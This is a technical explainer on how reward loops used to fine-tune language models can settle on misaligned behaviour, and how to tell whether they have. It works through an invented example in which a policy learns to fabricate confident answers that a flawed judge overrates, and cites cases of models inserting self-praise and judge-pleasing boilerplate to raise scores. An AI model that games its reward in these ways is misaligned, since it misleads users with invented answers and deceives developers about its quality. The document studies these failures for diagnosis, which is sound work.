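# How to tell whether a converged reward loop has settled on misaligned behaviour

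## Reward loops and how they settle

A reward loop is a way of training a language model in which the model answers prompts, a second system scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers run such loops after a model has learned to predict text, to make it more helpful, more accurate or safer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. Developers use this separate model because training produces more answers than people could rate.

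With enough training, a reward loop tends to settle, meaning that the average score stops rising and the model's answers stop changing much. By then the model may be doing what people want, or it may have learned a way of answering that the scoring system overrates. The training curves can look alike in both cases.

### The parts, and one pass through them

The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The *judge* is the reward model or language model that gives each response a numerical score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loops by what produces the score: a model fitted to human preferences, an AI judge that replaces the human annotators, or a program such as a unit test or a checker of mathematical answers.

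The example used throughout is invented. A model responds to factual questions by giving the correct answer, confidently inventing one, or deflecting. Before training, these make up 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 of its responses. The judge scores a correct answer 0.7, an invention 0.9 and a deflection 0.5. Inventions may score highest because they are specific and sound confident. The true value to the user is 0.8 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an invention and 0.4 for a deflection.

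*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes a single pass of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. The policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, and each receives a score. The algorithm then computes each response's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers that score 0.7, one invented answer that scores 0.9 and five deflections that score 0.5. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.71, the invented answer +2.12 and each deflection −0.71. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, but a cap limits how far a single step can go.

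The single invention is therefore reinforced three times as strongly as a correct answer. Inventions are rare at the start, but about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the idealised process as selection, in which probability moves from types of answer that score below average to types that score above it.

One more part holds the policy back. Most versions of the loop subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which *BFS-PO* (2026) describes as usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

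KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the reference model, and the sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the score stands for

The judge's score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for what people want, which nobody can observe directly across all prompts and responses. A *gold reward* is a more trusted measure of quality, such as careful human ratings, an exact check or a stronger judge, but it can still be wrong. The invented case includes the true values, which no real project has.

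*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward by means that do not serve the goal behind it. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower, formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy strictly lowers the expected true reward. A policy that picks up some worthless tricks while still improving overall is hacking only in the broader sense. That sense is more useful for diagnosis because it covers tricks that have not yet done net harm.

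### Where a loop comes to rest

A *fixed point* is a state of the loop that another round of training leaves unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes the condition for GRPO as p* = h(p*), where p is the probability of a successful answer and h maps p to its value after one iteration. It finds that the probability of success is higher at the fixed point than in the reference model, and that local convergence is guaranteed only if β exceeds a lower bound. The reward there is an exact check of success, so a higher score means a better answer. With a learned judge, the fixed-point condition includes no measure of quality. A flat score is even weaker evidence of quality, because training can stall without reaching a fixed point.

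For a frozen judge and a fixed reference model, the resting place has an exact formula. The loop maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, and the policy that does so is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where

- π(y) is the settled probability of response y;
- π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model;
- r(y) is the judge's score;
- β is the strength of the KL penalty;
- ∝ means "proportional to": one divides the results by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one.

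*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot increase the objective, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the exponential. Only this policy reaches the maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that any other policy falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from the settled one.

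The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and says that fine-tuning research largely rediscovered it.

Only differences in score affect the fixed point, because a constant added to every r(y) cancels out. In the hypothetical case, the ratio of inventions to correct answers at the fixed point is (0.05/0.30) · exp(0.2/β). The judge overrates inventions, scoring them 0.2 higher than correct answers, and a small β magnifies the effect of this gap enormously because the gap is divided by β inside an exponential. A response with zero probability under the reference model π₀ can never appear, however high its score.

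Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that GRPO and the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) optimise surrogate objectives, and a run may also stop early. The formula is best read as describing the policy that the penalised objective pushes training towards.

### Three settled loops

With the penalty at β = 0.1, we multiply each starting share by exp(r/β) and divide by exp(5) to keep the numbers small. This gives 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 for correct answers, 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 for inventions and 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for deflections. Dividing each result by their sum, 5.60, gives settled shares of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.12. The table repeats the calculation for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

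| Penalty | Correct | Invention | Deflection | KL from start | Average judge score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | <0.01 | 2.46 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Every row below the first shows a settled loop, which another round of training against the same judge and reference would not change. The worst policy has the highest judge score. At β = 0.05, the model makes up nine in ten of its answers, and its value is a third of what it was before training. A loop that settles like this has reached a *misaligned fixed point*, where its behaviour is clearly worse, by what people want, than other behaviour it could have reached.

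In the row for β = 0.3, true value has risen slightly, so the narrow definition would find no reward hacking. But the share of inventions has more than doubled, which accounts for part of the gain in score. Tuning the penalty would not fix this loop, because the judge scores inventions above correct answers and β only controls how closely the policy follows those scores. True value peaks at about 0.52, close to β = 0.3, while a policy that always answered correctly would reach 0.8.

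A developer who tested this judge before training might well have approved it. Across the untrained model's responses, score and true value have a correlation of about +0.4, mostly because deflections are common and do poorly on both. Across the responses of the loop that settled at β = 0.1, the correlation is about −0.7, even though the judge is the same.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs a similar case, in which a response with a starting share of 2% has the highest score and the lowest true value. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, average true value first rises from its pre-training level of 0.743, then falls to 0.4. At a penalty coefficient of 0.02 it is about 0.85, because the judge ranks the two common responses correctly and the overrated response does not yet dominate. Moderate optimisation against a flawed judge can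 therefore raise true value, which is part of why the later damage is easy to miss.

All of this assumes a fixed reference model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that practical iterative methods can instead apply the penalty against the policy from the previous round. Each full round then multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. With such resets, a loop at β = 0.3 would match the table's 0.1 row after three rounds and its 0.05 row after six. The penalty would slow the loop, but the loop would still settle only when inventions made up all of its output.

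Some recipes drop the penalty. *AGPO* (2026) reports the best results on mathematical problems at β = 0, with 77.2% of first attempts correct on the MATH benchmark, against 76.3% at β = 0.001. It also reports a noticeable decline when training continued for hundreds of steps. Without a penalty, the formula no longer balances score against closeness to the starting model, so a good result may depend on when the developer stops training.

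### When the judge changes as well

The judge so far has been frozen, meaning that developers train it once and don't update it. A common way to reduce its errors is to retrain it periodically on new comparisons of the policy's current responses. The judge's training data would then include inventions, raters would mark them down, and the score of 0.9 should fall. A fixed point of this loop is a policy and a judge that each leave the other unchanged.

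Retraining does not guarantee a good pair of judge and policy, because the judge learns only about what the policy produces, and the policy produces what the judge already scores highly. Gauthier and colleagues prove this in a simplified model where a response is a point in space, the judge is a linear function and true value has a single peak. In each round, the policy moves to its best response under the current judge, and the judge then updates on the true value of that response. These updates change the length of the judge's weight vector but not its direction, so the policy can only move along the line set by the judge's random starting weights. Under conditions on the learning rate and the other constants, the loop converges smoothly to a point beyond the best one on that line, even though the labels are honest in every round.

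A linear judge is very weak, and in the paper's experiments with small neural networks, giving the judge more capacity often improved the results substantially. The paper also tested a correction that makes the policy's objective account for the policy's effect on the judge's next update. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, the corrected loop beat the standard one on 440 of 817 test prompts, lost on 256 and tied on the rest. That version needed access to the preferences that a real loop has to estimate. A version without that access won on 242 prompts, lost on 201 and tied on 374. Another language model picked the winners, so these results are modest evidence that the standard loop had settled on worse behaviour than it needed to.

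In the remaining kind of loop, the model judges itself. In each iteration of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model generates responses, scores them when prompted to act as a judge, and trains on the resulting preferences. Both its answers and its judging improved over the iterations, though according to the paper the gains would probably saturate in realistic settings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a role in which the same model compares its own judgements, so that its judging is trained too. Neither design needs new human labels once the loop is running. This makes them attractive, but it also means that nothing outside the model corrects a blind spot shared by its answering and its judging.

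*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the simplest form of self-judging, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With a KL penalty of weight β against the current policy, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. If each behaviour in the invented case is a single response and β = 1, deflection grows from 0.65 to 0.82 after one round and 0.96 after two, while inventions nearly disappear. The loop settles on a model that deflects every question, and the true value falls from 0.51 to 0.4. If correct answers had been the most common response at the start, the loop would have settled on them instead, with a true value of 0.8.

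## Stability, convergence and plateau, and what each one shows

The self-judging loop that settled on deflecting every question would have produced smooth curves and a flat reward, just as it would have if it had settled on correct answers. Developers may call either run stable, converged or optimised, but these are different properties, and a run can be stable without having converged, or converged without being optimised.

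*Training stability* means that the training curves do not spike, diverge or collapse. A run whose reward is still climbing steadily is stable but has not plateaued yet.

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the average proxy reward stays flat. The policy can still change during a plateau, because different mixtures of answers can have the same average score. In the invented case, a policy that always answers correctly and one that invents half of its answers and deflects the rest both average 0.7, but the first has a true value of 0.8 and the second 0.25. Training is unlikely to lead straight from one to the other, but a gain on one kind of prompt can offset a loss on another and keep the average flat.

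*Convergence* means the policy is approaching a fixed point, so each further round changes it less. A developer has to confirm this by comparing the policy's answers or probabilities at different times, because the reward curve alone is not enough. A policy can converge far below the highest available score. Suppose the policy deflects every question. Every answer scores 0.5, so the loop has nothing better to reinforce and the policy stays where it is, even though the judge would give an invented answer 0.9.

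An *optimum* is a policy that achieves the highest possible value of the loop's objective, which is the average judge score minus any KL penalty. The invented loop at β = 0.05 reached its optimum by making up nine in ten of its answers.

Technical reports sometimes fail to separate these ideas. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes training language models to simulate software environments, discusses training stability in terms of a collapse in the variance of the reward, the choice of a reward that converges reliably, and a policy that raised its scores by inserting praise of its own output. Unlike a collapse, which would disturb the training curves, self-praise can raise the reward quite smoothly.

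### Why a reward goes flat

A flat reward has at least six possible causes. One is that the policy has reached the judge's optimum, where no answer it could give would score higher.

The reward may also have plateaued because scores have reached the top of the scale. A judge that marks out of ten cannot reward an improvement on an answer that already gets ten. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found this problem in machine translation, where judges that scored each translation separately gave top marks to candidates of clearly different quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro could often detect differences that did not show in its separate scores. On a set of difficult translations between Chinese and English, it ranked an expert's version above a machine's in 51% of pairs when it scored them separately and in 89% when it saw them together.

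A KL penalty can stop the rise in score much earlier. The policy moves until the added penalty for diverging further equals the next small gain in score. The invented loop at β = 0.3 stopped at an average score of 0.64, although answers scoring 0.9 were still available.

Many training schedules also shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On a cosine schedule that decays to zero, the rate is about 2.4% of its peak when 90% of the run is over. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) model how the reward approaches its plateau. They find that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate, provided there is no momentum and no delay in refreshing the policy that generates the answers. At 2.4% of the peak rate, the same progress would take about forty times as many steps as at the peak, so the reward curve would flatten even if the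 policy still had a lot to learn.

A policy may also stop exploring. The loop can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, and as training concentrates probability on a few answers, the policy stops sampling the alternatives. Researchers track this with *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on grade-school mathematics, using groups of 4 and 16 answers, and entropy fell in every run while the KL divergence rose. They treat falling entropy as comparatively harmless once the reward has levelled off, and as a warning sign if it happens earlier.

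Finally, the judge may give all the sampled answers the same score, which leaves the loop nothing to learn from. Other measurements help to distinguish these causes, and the table lists what to expect from each.

| Cause of the flat reward | What else the logs would show | What could restart improvement in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's optimum reached | No sampled answer beats the usual one, even when sampling is more varied | Only a different judge |
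| Ceiling of the scale | Average near the maximum, with many answers at the top mark | A finer scale, or comparison side by side |
| KL penalty balances the gain | Scores still differ within groups; KL divergence steady above zero | A smaller β |
| Tied answers | Varied answers with identical scores | A judge that separates them, or other prompts |
| No exploration | Low entropy and nearly identical answers | New demonstrations, or more varied sampling |
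| Learning rate decayed | Scores still differ, but the policy's parameters hardly move | A higher learning rate |

### When every answer gets the same score

Tied scores stop learning because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. In symbols, the advantage described earlier is, for answer *i*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If eight answers to a prompt all score 9, each score minus the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation, which makes every advantage 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. The update weights each answer by its advantage, so it favours none of them. The same happens if all eight answers score 2, because the level of the reward doesn't affect the update when every score is equal.

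Ties become more frequent as a policy grows more consistent. If 95% of answers to a prompt score 9 and the rest score 5, all eight answers in a group get the same score about 66% of the time. At 99%, this happens about 92% of the time. The percentages are the same if the common score is the low one, so a policy that nearly always fails also gets very little signal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, reports that the number of prompts with all answers correct kept rising during training. It addresses this by sampling extra prompts and discarding those on which the answers are all right or all wrong. With this change, training reached the same performance faster.

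Learned judges produce ties too, as those exact checks of right and wrong answers did. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and tied 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference labels. When it compared tied answers side by side, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time. Landesberg did not train a policy on these scores, but a GRPO loop that used them would lose information the judge could supply. The loss can be harder to notice in loops that combine a judge with an exact check. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge score constant within a group adds nothing to the ranking, so the check alone decides which answers the loop favours.

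A near-tie has a very different effect from an exact tie. If seven answers score 9 and one scores 9.1, the higher-scoring answer has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 10. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a trivial preference or noise in the judge can drive the update.

Without that division, a small spread in scores weakens the update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove this for the plain average reward. For a single prompt,

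size of gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where

- L is the length of the output;
- γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters;
- σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers.

A thousandfold fall in σ cuts this limit on the gradient a hundredfold. The limit does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient can vanish even when the policy is doing badly. In three of the seven datasets studied, many prompts had both a low average reward and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little for them. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training on example answers worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The low plateau had therefore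 come from the starting policy, and the model could learn to give much better answers.

The judge can cause the same problem even if it ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. When the variance is low, the objective is flat, so a small step in any direction changes it little. To test this, they used a strong reward model as the gold reward and made a second judge by compressing its scores without changing their order, which kept the judge perfectly accurate. Training against this judge raised the gold reward more slowly than training against learned judges that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. With long enough training against a learned judge, though,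 the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A plateau can therefore occur because the judge's scores vary too little, and a judge that avoids this may still lead the policy to a worse result.

The policy can still change when the advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 mathematical problems on which a small model's 512 attempts were all correct or all wrong. The reward gave no signal on these problems, so the KL term dominated the update. In a loop with a KL penalty, groups with tied rewards pull the policy back towards the reference model, and updates from other prompts change it too.

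### Plateaus that end

A flat stretch may also come before a rise. The formula that Ghosh and colleagues fit to their training curves has a slow start, a rapid phase and a plateau. In its basic form, a run makes less than 2% of its eventual gain in the first fifth of the time it takes to reach its steepest point. A developer who looked only at this early stretch could mistake it for the plateau.

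Rare answers can produce the same pattern much later. Suppose a policy's answers all get the same score, except for a trick that scores higher and appears once in a million answers. About one in 125,000 groups of eight will contain the trick. If the loop scores 125 groups at each step, the trick will take about 1,000 steps on average to appear, and the reward will be flat until then. When it does appear, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, because the other seven answers are tied. The cap on each update may limit the immediate effect, but each reinforcement makes the trick more likely to appear again.

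During the wait, the policy looks settled but is not at a fixed point, because training will change it once the trick appears. Later sections describe hacking that began late in training and policies that changed strategy after reaching the judge's maximum score.

### The inference from a flat reward to a good policy

The mistaken inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward has stopped rising, so the policy is near the judge's best.
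2. The judge tracks what people want.
3. So the policy does what people want.

The first premise holds if the policy has reached the judge's optimum or the top of the scale. It can be false if the reward flattened because of the penalty, tied answers, a lack of exploration or the learning rate. Developers can check for some of these causes. In the runs that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the share of prompts whose answers all received the same reward grew during training, most visibly for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model. Part of the flattening could therefore come from a loss of signal. Their reward checked answers exactly, so the models may have solved some of those prompts.

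Developers usually support the second premise by measuring how well the judge agrees with human labels, but the result depends heavily on which answers they compare. The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts tending to get good answers and others bad ones, which doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. The lower figure matters more for GRPO training, which compares answers to the same prompt.

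A judge's agreement with human labels can also drop on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An optimiser then raised the pass rate of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by wrapping them in meaningless boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. That loop rewrote prompts rather than training a model's weights, but it put the same kind of pressure on the judge. Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in reward models. The reward model that was most accurate on a standard set of answers, at 76%, was the least accurate on the policy's own answers, at 59%.

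Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A judge's scores can track what people want across most answers and still be wrong for the few it scores highest, and training moves the policy towards those few. The invented judge looked sound before training but failed in this way.

The premises are also in tension. If the judge is flawed, a loop that stalls early may do less harm than one that reaches the judge's optimum, as happened with the invented loop that had the strongest penalty. The better the evidence that a policy has reached that optimum, the more the case for its behaviour depends on the judge being right about the answers found there.

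### How much a plateau should change the estimate

The weakness of a plateau as evidence can be put in numbers. A *likelihood ratio* compares how often a result occurs in misaligned loops with how often it occurs in good ones, and Bayes' rule uses the ratio to update an estimate:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | misaligned) / P(result | good)

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts with a 30% probability that a loop has settled on misaligned behaviour, and that 90% of misaligned loops and 95% of good loops reach a plateau. The prior odds of misalignment are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95 = 0.947, so the odds after seeing a plateau are 0.406, or a probability of about 29%. The developer learns almost nothing from the plateau because both kinds of loop nearly always reach one.

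The table repeats the calculation for other results, again with invented rates. The "better test" stands for any diagnostic that misaligned loops fail much more often than good ones.

| Result | Rate in misaligned loops | Rate in good loops | Likelihood ratio | A 30% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| No plateau | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 46% |
| Spikes in the curves | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 63% |
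| No spikes | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Fails a better test | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 72% |
| Passes a better test | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |

Diagnostics can be compared by how likely a given result is at a misaligned fixed point relative to a good one. A pass and a failure each have their own ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the result barely changes the estimate of whether the loop is misaligned, however precise the measurement.

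Repeating the run with different random seeds adds less evidence than it may seem to, because every run uses the same judge. If the judge overrates inventions, every run can settle on them and every reward curve can go flat, so one cannot simply multiply the ratios from ten runs.

### What stability does rule out

Stability is still worth having, because some failures show clearly in the curves. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search tool, and ordinary GRPO collapsed within about 300 steps for every model tested. In one comparison, a weak version of the paper's correction only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a stronger version kept training stable. A smooth curve is good evidence that a run has avoided this kind of collapse.

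Stability is weak evidence about what the policy has learned. The runs that Ghosh and colleagues examined were all stable, with bounded gradients. With groups of four answers, however, two of the three models improved more slowly on held-out problems than on training problems, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reward hacking. The evidence for this interpretation is thin, because they used only two random seeds and measured held-out performance only every 100 steps. They attribute the poor fit of the held-out curves at that group size to the sparse measurement. Both rewards were also exact checks of the answer, so a gap between them could be ordinary overfitting to the training problems. Even so, the standard measures of stability did not reveal the difference.

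Instability can be a useful warning. In some self-training runs, the reward and the KL divergence spike together when hacking begins, and a developer who sees this should check the answers straight away. With the table's illustrative rates, spikes would raise a 30% estimate to 63%, but their absence would lower it only to 27%. A policy that learns to flatter its judge a little more at each step may never produce a spike.

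## What makes a fixed point misaligned

A smooth, flat reward curve leaves open whether the settled behaviour is good, and answering that requires a baseline. One baseline is the starting policy, because a loop that leaves users worse off than the untrained model did should not have run. The other is the best policy the loop could have reached. Let V(π) be the average true value of a policy's answers and δ the smallest difference that matters in practice. The settled policy πₛ is worse than the starting baseline if

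V(πₛ) < V(π₀) − δ

and worse than the reachable baseline if

V(πₛ) < V(π_best) − δ

A fixed point is misaligned if it meets the second condition. Any policy that meets the first condition also meets the second, since the loop could always have stayed where it began. Only the second holds when training has improved the model but left it well short of what it could have become.

The phrase "could have reached" needs a precise definition. In the invented case from the first section, tuning the penalty alone gives a true value of at most about 0.52, while a policy that always answers correctly has 0.8. A fairer comparison keeps the starting model, prompts and penalty but replaces the judge with one that scores every answer at its true value, so any shortfall in the original loop is due to its judge.

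| Penalty | Value at the start | Settled value, flawed judge | Settled value, accurate judge | Worse than the start? | Worse than the reachable baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| β = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| β = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

With δ = 0.05, a developer would approve the β = 0.3 loop if they compared it only with the untrained model, even though the same model would have reached 0.65 with an accurate judge.

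The starting model is an easier baseline to use than the best reachable policy, which developers rarely know, because they can save the starting model and measure it. Finding one clearly better policy that the same training could have produced is enough to show misalignment, but failing to find one does not rule it out.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting baseline, the base policy. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and the optimised policy must earn less true reward than the base policy. The invented judge meets the first condition, and the loops at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 meet the second.

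### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and lost diversity

Reward hacking is one of several ways to reach a misaligned fixed point. A policy that has stopped exploring can also settle on poor behaviour, such as deflecting every question, without having found an exploit. Hacking can also occur without much harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an exploit may raise the proxy and leave task quality unchanged. Reward hacking includes exploiting a learned judge, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling these mechanisms into one rate.

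A judge can be hackable even when the loop has settled on good behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If every randomised policy is allowed, this holds for any two rewards that rank policies differently, unless one of them is constant. Almost every learned judge is therefore hackable, so knowing that a judge is hackable doesn't help distinguish a good fixed point from a bad one.

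Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while true quality falls, so detecting it takes at least two checkpoints. A loop may overoptimise for a while and still finish with higher true quality than it started with. It may also reach a misaligned fixed point without any decline in true quality. For example, the β = 0.3 loop could improve slightly and stop far too low.

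A policy loses diversity when it gives fewer distinct answers. This is harmless for a factual question if the remaining answer is correct, but it matters for creative writing, or when another system picks the best of several attempts. Encouraging diversity can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but made a single attempt less likely to be right.

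### Stable points and optimal points

A judge that developers retrain on the policy's answers learns from data it helped create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in general. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that appear once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z. The framework defines two conditions:

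- θ is *performatively stable* if no other parameters have a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if no other parameters θ′ have a lower average loss on D(θ′), the data that θ′ would produce. A model's average loss on its own data is its *performative risk*.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. In a reward loop, θ can stand for the judge, D(θ) for the labelled answers of a policy trained on that judge, and the loss for the judge's errors in predicting labels. A stable judge fits the current labelled answers as well as it can, but those answers may still be much worse than the ones a policy trained on another judge would have produced.

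The gap between stable and optimal can be small. In a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast shifts the odds. The stable forecast has parameter μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast has a parameter of 0.25 and an expected squared error of 0.188, while the optimal one has a parameter of 0.33 and an error of 0.183. The optimal forecast is more confident because a more confident forecast makes this coin more predictable.

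Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/s

where

- ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change (with distance between distributions measured by the earth mover's distance);
- γ is the strength of the loss's convexity, meaning how sharply it must curve upwards around its minimum;
- s limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as the parameters or data change.

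Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εs/γ. Retraining can fail to converge if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, if its gradient changes too abruptly, or if ε is too large. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates forever between forecasting 0 and forecasting 1.

Under a further theorem, every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But L can be so large that the bound excludes nothing. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable point can have the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin, even with a strongly convex loss.

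The construction has a single data point at z = εθ and a loss of −sθz + (γ/2)θ². With s = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ limited to the range −10 to 10, a loop that starts at θ = 10 has its data point at 8 and a loss of −30. Retraining on that data gives θ = 8 and lowers the loss to −32. Deploying the new model then moves the data point to 6.4, which raises the loss to −19.2. Each later round also lowers the loss on the current data, then raises it by more when the data shifts in response to the new model. The loop converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest that any θ in the range gives once the data has responded. The convergence theorem still applies, because ε is below γ/s.

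In this construction, retraining moves toward the worst point whenever ε is between γ/2s and γ/s. Below that range, the stable point is also the best one. This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

A language-model loop breaks most of the convergence theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | In a language-model loop |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss | Fails for neural networks, where many different parameter settings can give equally good fits |
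| Gradient changes gradually | May hold near one setting, but developers do not know the constant |
| Data respond weakly to the judge | Can fail under a weak KL penalty: at β = 0.05, adding 0.1 to one answer's score multiplies its odds by 7.4 |
| Same judge always leads to the same data | Fails if the policy carries over its training from earlier rounds, or if users change |
| Each round finds the exact best fit | Fails, because training takes gradient steps; a version of the theorem covers these but tolerates less feedback |

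Developers therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that their loop will converge, let alone to a single point. The warning from Miller and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because their loop meets every assumption in the table and still ends at the worst point.

### Neglected qualities as an equilibrium

A bad resting point can also arise with no feedback from policy to judge. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. They start from five axioms:

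1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. The number of quality dimensions grows with the number of possible tool combinations.

The main result uses the first four and assumes that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. The weight is λr + (1 − λ)w on a scored dimension and (1 − λ)w on an unscored one, where w is how much people value the dimension, r is its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score, rather than people's own priorities, drives behaviour. Quality on each dimension depends only on the effort put into it, with diminishing returns.

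Suppose the judge scores clarity and ignores accuracy, people value both equally, w and r are 1, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has one unit of effort, it puts 0.8 into clarity and 0.2 into accuracy, for a total value to people of 1.34. An even split would give 1.41. At λ = 0.9, accuracy gets 0.01 of the effort and the total falls to 1.09.

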